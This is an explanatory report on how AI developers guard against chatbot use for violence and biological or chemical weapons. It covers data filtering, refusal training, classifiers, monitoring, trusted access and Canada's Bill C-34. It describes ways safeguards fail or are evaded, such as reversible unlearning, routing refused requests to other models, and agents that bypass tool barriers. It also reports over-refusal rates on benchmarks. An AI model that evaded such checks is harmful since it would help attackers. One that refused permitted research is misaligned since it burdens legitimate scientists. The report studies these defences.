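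In OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), Tim Marple, a critic of OpenAI who worked on its investigations team in 2024, thinks Tumbler Ridge shows the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. In *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, Bruno (2026) warns that requiring companies to report every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police, but that the public cannot tell whether a company's safety system works if the company keeps its reporting threshold private.

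US law requires companies to report child abuse material when they find it, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports to the American clearing house for January to June 2026. That gives an idea of how many reports a legal requirement can produce. Intentions are harder to recognise than illegal images, because reviewers have to guess what someone will do, while they can often identify an illegal image from the image alone. A company that faced penalties for missed threats but none for needless reports would probably report far too many people.

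Canada's government introduced a milder proposal in June 2026. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation if a user expresses an intention to cause death or serious injury, and to direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available at that moment. This would make redirection compulsory for violence as well as for suicide. However, it depends on a suitable service existing, and someone who wants to build a chemical weapon may reach a volunteer trained to talk to people in despair.

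The bill would require companies to disclose their criteria for notifying the police. According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, a new regulator would also issue guidelines on when to alert the Royal Canadian Mounted Police to signs that a person will kill or seriously harm someone. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes this as a duty to be transparent, not a duty to report. Disclosure would answer Bruno's objection to secret thresholds, but it would not satisfy Marple.

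British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted. In June, officials thought the bill could take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up, according to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots*. The bill was still in committee on 1 December, when the minister responsible, Marc Miller, appeared there and afterwards told reporters he was open to reasonable amendments. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association warned that platforms could suppress lawful expression to avoid fines, according to Head Topics' *Miller Open to Amending Digital Safety Bill C-34 Amid Censorship Concerns*.

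### Privacy and the people who might stop talking

The law professor Michael Geist made the privacy objection in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI Chatbots* (2026), before the government introduced the bill. A social media post can reach a large audience, but usually only the user and the provider can see a conversation with a chatbot, which makes it more like a private message. Canada's previous online harms bill exempted private messages and did not generally require companies to search for harmful content. Geist argued that a duty to report dangerous chats would almost inevitably require companies to monitor private conversations.

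For OpenAI, a legal duty would mostly regulate monitoring the company already does. But it would also bind companies that would prefer to look less closely, and it would make the practice harder to end.

A chatbot has to process every message to answer it, so it can refuse or suggest a helpline without anyone else learning what the user wrote. The user loses much more privacy if an employee reads the conversation, and more still if the police do. This is a good reason to rely on automated redirection for weak signs and keep human review for strong ones. It does not fully answer the privacy objection, because a system that looks for patterns across months of chats has to retain and connect them.

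Monitoring could also undermine prevention if people in distress stop talking. Someone with violent thoughts who fears a police visit may say nothing, and then nobody can suggest help. It is hard to measure how often this happens, because people leave no record of what they decide not to type.

Laws requiring therapists to warn of dangerous patients provide some indirect evidence on whether reporting prevents violence. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and estimated that these laws had increased homicides by about 5 per cent. Patients may have confided less, or therapists may have avoided those who seemed dangerous. His data cannot show which, and people may treat a chatbot quite differently from a therapist. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more reporting always reduces violence.

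Supporters of referral can answer that the 200 or so referrals in the third quarter of 2026 are very few for a service as large as ChatGPT. But people decide what to type based on what they think might happen, and a user who doesn't know the threshold for referral may imagine a much lower one. Publishing a clear threshold, with figures on how often referrals turn out to be mistaken, could reassure frightened users. A careful attacker would also learn what to leave out, although he can already guess that he shouldn't announce his plans.

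## How can a developer keep a weapon formula out of reach?

A developer can remove dangerous material from a model's training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and use classifiers to block requests and answers that the model would let through. Removing data works best when somebody has already published the formula.

A known formula has already been written down, perhaps in a scientific paper or a history of an old weapons programme, and a model trained on that text may be able to repeat or explain it. If the formula is new, the model would have to help design it. Known formulas are probably the more pressing problem with terrorists, since Bajema and Zarka's experts thought most non-state groups would copy an old method. New ones matter more with states and skilled teams, the users Anthropic had in mind for its CB-2 threshold.

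A developer can search its training data for documents that contain a known formula, but this won't find a formula that nobody has written down yet. The developer could remove the background knowledge needed to design a new one, but much of this is ordinary biology or chemistry. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) warns that dangerous abilities can also emerge from combining training data that looks harmless separately.

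The brief sorts safeguards against biological misuse into five categories:

| Category | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | Keeps dangerous knowledge or skills out of the model | Filtering the training data |
| Behavioural alignment | Shapes how the model responds to requests | Training it to refuse |
| Detection and intervention | Checks what users ask and what the model answers | Classifiers |
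| Access control | Limits who can use which abilities | Identity checks |
| Ecosystem measures | Helps others to defend against attacks | Sharing information with companies that make DNA |

The categories would suit chemical and nuclear weapons about equally well. In July 2025 every member company's safety framework mentioned refusal training and automated monitoring, but only some mentioned data filtering. Access control and ecosystem measures matter more once an attacker has started practical work.

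### Removing dangerous material from training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word in a collection of text. A developer can filter this collection by finding and deleting dangerous documents before training starts. The collection is far too large for people to read, so software has to search it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed tests of this method, by researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms typical of hazardous biology, and about 92 per cent contained too few to be flagged. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, could then judge the rest by their meaning. The whole process used less than 1 per cent of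 the computing needed to train the model.

For the main part of training, the researchers deleted every document that the word search had caught, about 8 per cent of the total, without using the classifier. They used the classifier only in a final phase with more specialised text, where it classified nearly half of the documents caught by the word search as harmless and so reduced the share deleted from about 9 to 5 per cent. Filtering by words alone takes little computing power, but it discards a lot of ordinary science.

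O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and compared filtered with unfiltered versions. They tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions, which covered related but less dangerous biology rather than real weapons knowledge. Anyone who always picked the longest of the four answers would get 46 per cent right, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also tried a format in which the model never saw the possible answers side by side, and on this the filtered models did no better than chance.

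The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense. But the researchers tested knowledge of harmless biology with school and college questions, and left out virology and medical genomics because these overlapped too much with the hazardous topics. Virologists would probably be the first to notice the missing knowledge, and the study provides little evidence of how much that would hinder their work.

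Filtering was also more durable than the alternatives. Developers can try to make a finished model "unlearn" a subject, but according to the Frontier Model Forum, people can often reverse this with modest effort. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, even training on unrelated text quickly undid a leading method of suppressing knowledge after pretraining. The filtered models did not regain the filtered knowledge after the same treatment, and they resisted relearning it through 10,000 steps of training on biology texts related to the threat. This durability matters most for open-weight models, but it also helps a company that keeps its model private, because a model that lacks the knowledge can reveal less if another safeguard fails.

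However, a filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. A chatbot that can search the web could therefore recover some of what the filter removed. The researchers point out that a person could run the same search without the chatbot, so the extra help may be small. They also suggest that a company could use this by connecting its model to a database of sensitive knowledge only when a trusted user needs it.

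Teaching a model false information worked less well. The researchers had another model rewrite the hazardous texts with errors, then used the results in training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspected the false texts had made the models familiar enough with the subject to help them guess. Even if the method worked, it could seriously mislead a legitimate scientist who had no reason to suspect the answers were wrong.

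Models with 6.9 billion parameters are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so it is uncertain whether these results would hold for larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes encouraging work by Rathi and Radford, who found that filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models than in smaller ones. But their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters.

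In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. Training normally makes a model better at predicting text. At intervals during pretraining, they did the reverse with text on the unwanted subject, making the model worse at predicting it. Restoring the missing knowledge to a one-billion-parameter model would then take more than 20 times as much further training text as after filtering alone. They used medical text as a stand-in for dangerous material, so the result is promising for the method, but it also shows that a developer who chose the wrong target could thoroughly remove useful knowledge.

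*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping hazardous sentences in the training text and putting a marker before each one, to teach the model which questions to refuse without losing its knowledge of related science. This may suit subjects in which dangerous and harmless facts are closely connected, but it gives up the main advantage of filtering, because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model if the refusals fail.

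Filtering also raises a political objection. *Position* (2026) argues that AI safety researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. A government could use a word filter to remove a historical event from a model's training data, and a more sophisticated filter to remove a point of view. Users might never know, because the model would lack the information rather than visibly refuse to give it. Developers therefore have a reason to publish what kinds of material they remove, although they could hardly publish the full list for weapons.

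A developer also has to decide how dangerous information must be before removing it. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) propose three grades in *BioTIER*. The most dangerous grade is a very small part of biology and includes practical instructions for obtaining the worst pathogens. They would remove this from training data and have models refuse to discuss it with anyone except researchers checking that the removal worked. The middle grade covers legitimate research that someone could misuse, such as general methods of engineering viruses, and they would make it available to verified scientists. Anyone could ask about the rest, including harmless aspects of alarming subjects.

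Grading is more precise than the Department of Homeland Security's 2024 suggestion of criteria for protecting sensitive data, because it specifies who should have access to what. But Marshall and colleagues admit that setting the boundaries between grades takes subjective judgement. The grades will also need regular revision, because a harmless-looking finding may become dangerous when someone discovers a new use for it.

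Filtering has been the main safeguard for biological design models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences and can propose new ones. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the DNA they trained it on, and ESM3-open's developers left out a large set of viral proteins. Biological design models are the most obviously suited to producing a new formula, and refusal training is hard to apply to them because, as the Frontier Model Forum explains, it is unclear what counts as a dangerous output. A protein sequence does not reveal its purpose the way a sentence often does.

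### Training the model to refuse

After pretraining, a model will continue almost any text, including dangerous text. Developers then train it to act as an assistant, which includes refusal training. In one common method, they collect examples of requests with good responses, including refusals to explain how to make a bioweapon, and train the model to imitate them. In another, people compare several of the model's answers to the same question, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones people preferred. Some developers have an AI model make these comparisons according to written principles, because this is easier to do on a large scale.

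The training examples have to include helpful answers to harmless questions. If every example about viruses is a refusal, the model might learn to refuse anyone who mentions a virus.

Refusal training has an advantage over filtering when the formula is new, because a model can refuse to help design a more harmful organism that no document describes, provided it recognises what the user wants. The developer can also train the model to refuse a few specific requests and still help with a lot of ordinary virology, whereas filtering out a document also removes everything useful in it.

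Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it changes the model's surface behaviour but not its capabilities, and further training can undo it. Attackers sometimes get past each kind of safeguard, which is one reason developers use several at once.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier gives the developer a second check that does not depend on whether the main model refuses. The developer can also change the classifier without retraining the main model.

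Anthropic trains its "constitutional classifiers" from rules, written in ordinary language, about what users may and may not get. For example, Anthropic says Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with synthesising Schedule 1 chemicals, the most strictly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A language model uses the rules to generate many artificial conversations, and the classifier learns from them to distinguish acceptable conversations from dangerous ones.

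*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. It also increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations. That is a small number on which to base an estimate, but a similar rate across a service with millions of users would annoy many people.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs less computing. While the main model writes an answer, it produces internal numbers that the company would normally discard. A very simple program, called a probe, uses these numbers to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. This adds almost no computing because the main model has already done the calculations. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a larger classifier, which considered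 the question and answer together. The system then combined the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange. Anthropic puts the extra computing at about 1 per cent.

The researchers ran the new system silently on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026. It would have refused 0.05 per cent of queries, or one in 2,000. Anthropic calls this an 87 per cent drop from the original rate of 0.38 per cent. But when Cunningham and colleagues tested a classifier system of the older design, it refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic. Compared with that figure, the rate fell by about a third. The saving in computing was much larger, since the new system used 3.5 per cent as much as the older one.

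An average over all traffic can also hide a serious problem for a few users. Suppose that one query in 1,000 concerns legitimate work on dangerous pathogens, and that all the wrong refusals are of these queries. If the classifier wrongly refused one query in 2,000 overall, it would block half of them. The real share is probably much lower, but the errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

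A company may also not know which information about nuclear weapons is secret, so Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff tested Claude for a year in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish conversations about weapons development from those about energy, medicine or policy. The list was classified at a low enough level to share, so Anthropic could build a classifier from it without learning the secrets behind it.

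To protect users' privacy, Anthropic tested the classifier on artificial prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The company reported that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. In August 2025, Anthropic announced an overall accuracy of 96 per cent, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

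The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems. The published percentages imply that only about a quarter of the prompts, or roughly 80, were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of harmless prompts would still have about a one in five chance of flagging none of the 80.

The classifier did make mistakes when Anthropic tried it on part of Claude's real traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. Another Anthropic system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. That is a useful check, but the testers were writing deliberately alarming prompts, and a real weapons scientist might ask something much less obvious.

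### How often models refuse, and how often they should not

BioTIER is also a benchmark of 542 questions written by 15 experts with doctorates. Of these, 398 come from the two more dangerous grades, and an ordinary user should not get an answer to them. The other 144 are harmless, though many concern subjects close to the dangerous ones. Marshall and colleagues, who work at SecureBio, put the questions to 52 models from ten developers between April and July 2026, asking each question ten times. They repeated the test on four of the models on 2 July:

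| Model | Dangerous questions refused, first test | Dangerous questions refused, 2 July | Harmless questions answered, first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | – | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | – | 98–100% |

The models that refused dangerous questions most often also refused legitimate ones most often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored best at refusing dangerous questions but worst at answering legitimate ones, refusing nearly a quarter of them. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98 per cent of the legitimate questions, but many of these models also answered most of the dangerous ones.

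Claude would refuse far fewer than a quarter of a student's ordinary biology questions. The experts deliberately included harmless questions about virology, laboratory safety and the history of bioweapons, and Claude's wrong refusals were concentrated on those topics. This caution therefore mostly burdens people whose legitimate work is close to dangerous subjects, such as vaccine researchers, clinicians, laboratory safety officers and emergency planners. Some of them are working to prevent the same disasters that the safeguard is meant to prevent.

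An unnecessary refusal wastes somebody's time, and enough of them could slow useful research. An answer to a dangerous question almost never leads to an attack, but the harm could be enormous if it did. Developers therefore have good reason to accept some wrong refusals on the most dangerous subjects and very few elsewhere. It is unclear how many are acceptable, because nobody knows how often a refusal stops an attacker.

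Gemini 3.1 Pro's results suggest that the conflict is avoidable. Its refusals of dangerous questions rose by 28 percentage points between the two tests, while the share of harmless questions it answered changed by no more than about two points. Nearly all its refusals in the second test came from filters on the service through which users reach the model, while none did in the first. This is encouraging evidence for separate classifiers. But GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 became noticeably more permissive over the same few weeks, so outside measurements of commercial models can quickly go out of date.

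BioTIER partly measures agreement with SecureBio's policy. Of the 398 questions that models are supposed to refuse, 149 concern legitimate but exploitable research, which Marshall and colleagues think verified scientists should be able to discuss. An unverified scientist may reasonably regard some of the refusals that BioTIER counts as correct as mistakes. Marshall and colleagues recommend trusted access, but they acknowledge that checking a person's identity is easier than checking their intentions.

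The benchmark also records only whether a model answers. A confident but wrong answer counts as a failure to refuse, even though it might set an attacker back. The researchers therefore treat the score as an upper limit on how much information someone could get, not as a measure of uplift. They asked single, direct questions in English, so the results may not hold for longer conversations or other languages.

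Most of the 52 models failed on one topic by answering every question about it. The topic, which the researchers don't name for safety reasons, accounted for more than 40 per cent of the leading models' errors. Developers seem to have missed the same thing, so one company's safeguards might not catch what another's let through.

A newer result also suggests that strong refusal is still unusual. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam refused 64.6 per cent of BioTIER's dangerous questions, which placed it second among the 13 models compared.

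### Does it help to withhold public information?

Much of what these safeguards withhold is available in libraries or online, where a determined person can read the original papers, so critics object that withholding it achieves little. *Deep Ignorance* gives this objection some support, arguing that a model that merely looks things up would probably add little to what a person could find with the same search tool.

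SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes the danger differently, as easy access to dangerous knowledge and "in-depth guidance through" it. A beginner who finds fifty papers still has to work out which ones matter and how they fit together. Some papers will be wrong or out of date, and most will leave out things their authors expected readers to know. A model that selects the right sources, corrects the errors and assembles a coherent plan may help a great deal without revealing anything secret.

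Controlled studies directly test this disagreement, because people in the comparison group can use the internet. People with language models did far better than people with only the internet, both on Zhang and colleagues' computer-based tasks and in Anthropic's 2025 planning trial. If public availability were all that mattered, the models should have made little difference. The comparison groups could have found much of the same information, but they didn't find it or couldn't use it in the time they had.

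The critics have better evidence from the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, where the models introduced errors about DNA assembly instead of correcting them. Anthropic's experts still found that the company's September 2026 model made serious mistakes. The evidence that AI selects and assembles public information well is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it reliably corrects errors in it.

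The objection also counts more against filtering than against refusal training and classifiers. Filtering stops a model from recalling a published fact, but the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use the fact when somebody supplied it. A filter may therefore do little to hinder an attacker who collects the papers himself and asks for help understanding them. Refusal training and classifiers can obstruct that help because they act on the conversation, wherever the information came from. If guidance is the main danger, filtering alone leaves most of it in place.

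A refusal also does less harm when the information is public. It delays an honest student and an attacker alike, by a few minutes if the fact is easy to find and by much longer if it takes weeks to find and understand. It is therefore hard to argue that withholding a particular piece of information does nothing to attackers yet greatly damages science. Critics can still argue that honest users vastly outnumber attackers, so many small delays add up to great harm. That is a strong reason not to refuse basic facts about disease or the history of chemical warfare.

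Experts need less guidance, so refusing to repeat a published method will do little to stop a trained microbiologist. An expert might want a model's help with a new formula, which nobody can look up, so the objection that the information is already public mostly fails. But such a request may look very much like ordinary research, and the developer then has to judge the person as well as the question.

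## What can a developer do once practical work has begun?

A developer can look for patterns in what someone asks over weeks, reserve its most useful help for scientists it has vetted, limit what AI agents do with biological tools, and warn other companies. These steps are harder than withholding a formula, because requests for practical help rarely look dangerous.

### Why practical questions are hard to judge

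Suppose someone's cells keep dying in the laboratory, and they ask a chatbot what they are doing wrong. They describe their equipment and what they have tried, but not what the cells are for. A vaccine researcher or an attacker could send this exact message, and a classifier trained to spot weapon formulas would not flag it.

A user's stated purpose doesn't always show whether the work is honest research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on snake venom. Because honest research can involve dangerous material, an attacker can plausibly describe the work as research. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that, according to Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat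 intelligence, people rarely ask a model outright to build a bioweapon. The danger comes from many small, specialised pieces of help.

A developer could refuse nearly all such questions. Anthropic came close to this when it launched Claude Fable 5, which passed almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic narrowed the block in August 2026, and says this cut the number of handovers by about 85 per cent in its tests. Fable 5 still handed over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists could not use it for much of their work.

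Switching to a weaker model is a reasonable response to an ambiguous question, since an honest user still gets some help. But the weaker model was Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic treats as able to help people with basic technical training make weapons. So the switch protects against Fable 5's extra ability, and Opus 5 needs strong safeguards of its own.

### Watching for patterns over weeks

Practical work goes wrong repeatedly. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, most beginners failed to complete the core sequence in eight weeks. An attacker may need a formula only once, but someone who relied on AI for similar laboratory work would probably keep coming back with questions, and each would give the developer another chance to notice.

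Suppose that a monitoring system flags 2 per cent of an attacker's messages and 0.1 per cent of an ordinary biologist's. Each sends 200 messages, and each message has the same independent chance of a flag. The developer can send a user's conversations to human reviewers after one flag or wait for three:

| Reviewers step in after | Chance of reviewing the attacker | Chance of reviewing the biologist |
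|---|---|---|
| One flag | 98% | 18% |
| Three flags | 76% | 0.1% |

Waiting for three flags misses more attackers but spares nearly all the biologists. However, these invented figures overstate how well the system would work. An attacker who never mentions anything suspicious may be missed for the same reason every time, however often he writes. A vaccine researcher who handles dangerous viruses might also trigger as many flags as an attacker, so counting flags would not tell them apart.

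Anthropic applies a broadly similar rule to scientists who receive its free credits. Its staff act when an organisation's requests reach what Anthropic calls "violation rate thresholds".

One of Anthropic's published cases shows how much a developer may have to read. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes a researcher outside the United States who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals and spreads through the air. Anthropic's classifiers blocked the researcher from using its more capable models, but the work continued on weaker ones. The long exchange gave Anthropic plenty of evidence, but the researcher received weeks of help before the ban.

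A group can also divide its questions among several people, so a developer has to connect accounts as well as messages. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic looked at 30 days of activity and identified about 35 "distinct research efforts" of possible concern. Specialists could examine 35 projects closely, but not thousands of separate flags. Anthropic still could not be certain whether the people involved meant harm.

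To find patterns, a developer has to store conversations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for its most capable model for biology, says the company keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* explains that Anthropic wants the data to detect new kinds of attack and reduce false alarms, and that it will then delete the data and not train models on it. Thirty days is about half the length of the laboratory trial, so the record of a slow attacker's early work could be deleted before the attacker finishes, unless the company keeps its flags for longer than the conversations.

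Longer storage would put more confidential research at risk. Anthropic plans to let business customers keep their conversations on their own systems, where automated monitoring would still check them. This suits a drug company with secrets to protect, but a customer that came under suspicion would be holding the evidence.

### Trusted access

Trusted access means giving sensitive capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. It helps most with scientists whose legitimate work resembles an attacker's, because monitoring is weakest there. In 2024, Callahan called for similar know-your-customer checks on users of specialised databases and tools, and developers now also apply them to general AI models.

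OpenAI and Anthropic both run such schemes:

| Scheme | Who it is for | What the developer checks | What users get |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with a legitimate need | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply and research purpose | OpenAI's main models for approved biology work |
| OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind preview | Institutions whose research clearly benefits the public | Government ID, business details, governance and security | OpenAI's most capable model for life science research |
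| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | Vetting by Anthropic | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is both an application form and a contract. An organisation may use the models only for the purposes in its approved application, such as developing vaccines, analysing genetic data or teaching under supervision. The contract also covers insider risk, the danger that someone with legitimate access will misuse it. Its controls include ways for staff to report misconduct, regular access reviews, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for insider threats.

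The terms for GPT-Rosalind are stricter. In *Request access*, OpenAI asks institutions to give access only to people with a defined and approved need, to give each person no more access than necessary, and to withdraw it promptly.

Some safeguards remain after approval. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a related scheme that gives members of selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects (those that could serve good or harmful ends). The models still refuse to help with weaponisation, and OpenAI still monitors for abuse.

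Anthropic's scheme is newer. In late August 2026, Anthropic was still working with the US government to set up its access programme for Mythos-class models, and biologists and chemists could use only its Opus models. By the time it released Mythos 5.2, life scientists could apply for access through the verification programme. Anthropic describes the organisations that use Mythos 5.2 as vetted, but its page for the model does not list the vetting criteria.

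### One researcher's request

OpenAI's ordinary safeguards could cut off a university virologist's questions about a vaccine experiment that keeps failing.

Her university has to apply for her, because OpenAI approves organisations. Someone with authority to act for the university fills in the form, identifying the institution, the proposed users and the project. OpenAI checks the applicant's identity and affiliation with the university, and that vaccine research fits the university's mission. It may ask for more documents. The university confirms which insider-risk controls it has and names the person responsible for them.

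OpenAI then approves vaccine development as a permitted use, and the virologist asks her question again. If the rules are the same as in OpenAI's scheme for selected institutions, she now gets a detailed answer about her experiment, but the model still refuses to help turn a virus into a weapon. OpenAI keeps monitoring her conversations.

Some months later, a student leaves the virologist's team, the university forgets to close his account, and a stranger starts using it. Once the university suspects this, it has 24 hours to tell OpenAI, which can suspend the university's access to the programme. A suspension may interrupt the virologist's work even though she has done nothing wrong.

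OpenAI now knows who the virologist is, who answers for her and what she is supposed to be working on. No one has established that she is harmless, but if she began asking about something unrelated to her vaccine, the change would be easier to notice than with an anonymous user.

### Who is left out, and who gets in

These requirements favour large institutions. A drug company already has compliance staff, but a three-person laboratory may have nobody to spare to monitor colleagues. OpenAI's scheme for selected institutions is open only to customers with service agreements, who apply through an account representative. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause "high friction for some researchers".

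A user called csernab complained on OpenAI's forum about trouble using the company's coding tool for biology (*Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*). People who replied recommended the trusted access form, which helps only researchers who belong to an organisation that can meet the conditions.

Developers have made some allowance for smaller groups. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use of GPT-Rosalind for defensive projects, such as tracking outbreaks. In a call for rare disease projects, Anthropic said that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. Universities could handle the paperwork and supervision for several small laboratories, though they would be responsible for people they may hardly know.

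Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, wants only trusted researchers to have such models. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), he says the United States must deny them to Russian, Chinese and North Korean researchers because those countries continue to develop biological weapons. Governments can also restrict access directly, as the US government did with export controls on Claude Mythos 5. After it lifted the controls, Anthropic restored access to the model for a set of US organisations.

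Excluding a whole country is crude, because most of its biologists have nothing to do with weapons and some are trying to prevent epidemics. But checking institutions one by one can also fail. In one of Anthropic's cases, a grant application described the researchers as civilians, although the work was linked to a military research institute. A developer that relied on the application would have missed the link. This case partly supports Weber's position, at least where a developer can't independently check what an institution does.

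Attackers could also gain access by stealing credentials. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's key to an AI service, a code that lets software use an account, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The hackers had no interest in biology, but a thief could use a trusted laboratory's key in the same way. OpenAI's 24-hour rule would help only after someone at the laboratory noticed the theft. Until then, the best protection is probably to limit what each account can do and watch for sudden changes in its use.

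Insiders are even harder to screen out. The army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters would probably have passed any check on identity, affiliation or purpose. Access reviews and colleagues who can report concerns might catch such a person, but those controls depend on the employer. But an expert like that needs less help from AI, and trusted access would leave investigators a record of what he asked and whose account he used.

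### Agents and biological tools

So far the user has asked questions and done the work himself, but an AI agent can do some of it for him. Agents are models that can plan, use other software and carry out many steps with little supervision. Scientists increasingly connect them to biological tools, which are programs that analyse or design genetic sequences and proteins.

Using biological tools normally takes training in both biology and computing, because the user has to choose the right tool, prepare the data and make sense of the results. In its July 2026 brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, the Frontier Model Forum warns that agents could do much of this for a beginner and help experts design more harmful organisms. It cites RAND tests in which agents could already choose and operate several biological tools at a basic level.

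Agents also change what a developer has to monitor. A user may type one innocuous sentence, after which the agent opens databases, writes code and passes results from one tool to another. Signs of danger may appear only in those steps. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends that developers monitor agents differently from chatbots, by looking at tool use, code and access to data. This may give a developer better evidence than a chat does, because an attacker who hides his purpose must still give a tool the protein he wants it to redesign. However, the forum notes that suitable data for training classifiers on such activity may be hard to find.

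For riskier work, the forum suggests restricting access, requiring extra authorisation, logging the agent's actions and having people review them. For example, an agent might be allowed to analyse a hospital's infection data but need approval before modifying a virus's genetic sequence. The forum also suggests giving trusted users with defensive projects access to these tools first.

The developer of a biological tool could instead build barriers into the tool. But the forum cites another RAND study from July 2026 whose results suggest that this is unlikely to be enough, because agents may ignore, bypass or disable the barriers. The model, the software that runs the agent, the tool and the computers it runs on may all need controls, and often nobody can coordinate them. Many biological tools are free to download, and the forum accepts that the companies behind the agents cannot monitor all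 these tools.

The brief calls its considerations preliminary and does not measure how well they would work. It also drew on experts from the companies that sell the agents. Still, its recommendation to monitor actions as well as conversations is sound, because an agent's most important steps may never appear in the conversation.

The last step is to let an agent order or direct physical experiments. Anthropic has built a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area and wants Claude to direct robots there with limited human intervention, according to a person quoted in *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters report published by Business Standard. The company's head of life sciences said this kind of automation was in its "very early innings", and a spokesperson said human oversight was essential for safety.

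A scientist who approves each experiment can catch the agent's mistakes, but this approval does not prevent misuse if the scientist is the attacker. Someone independent, such as the operator of a cloud laboratory or a DNA supplier that checks its orders, should approve orders from outside customers.

### Sharing warnings between developers

An attacker can split questions among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so that each company sees only a few ordinary questions and not the project they are part of.

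In the case linked to the military institute, the operator reached Claude through an intermediary that could pass refused requests to other companies' models. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the network, but Singh reports that the operator later returned under new identities. Another developer would benefit from knowing about the case, even without learning anyone's name.

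Anthropic says it shares its findings with governments and other AI companies where appropriate. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* commits the Forum to sharing information, but the Forum publishes material on biological threats only after experts have reviewed it, because a careless warning could show people how to do what it was meant to prevent. The public description of this work does not explain how one company passes a warning to another, or what the recipient should do with it.

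Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly bans a virologist and passes on her name, she could lose access to every major AI service at once, with no single company responsible for correcting the mistake. Companies can avoid this by sharing descriptions of suspicious behaviour instead of names, so that each recipient checks for it on its own service. This is safer for innocent people but less useful against a known person who keeps coming back, so sharing names may be justified when the evidence is strong and the person can appeal.

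### What Anthropic found, and what outsiders cannot check

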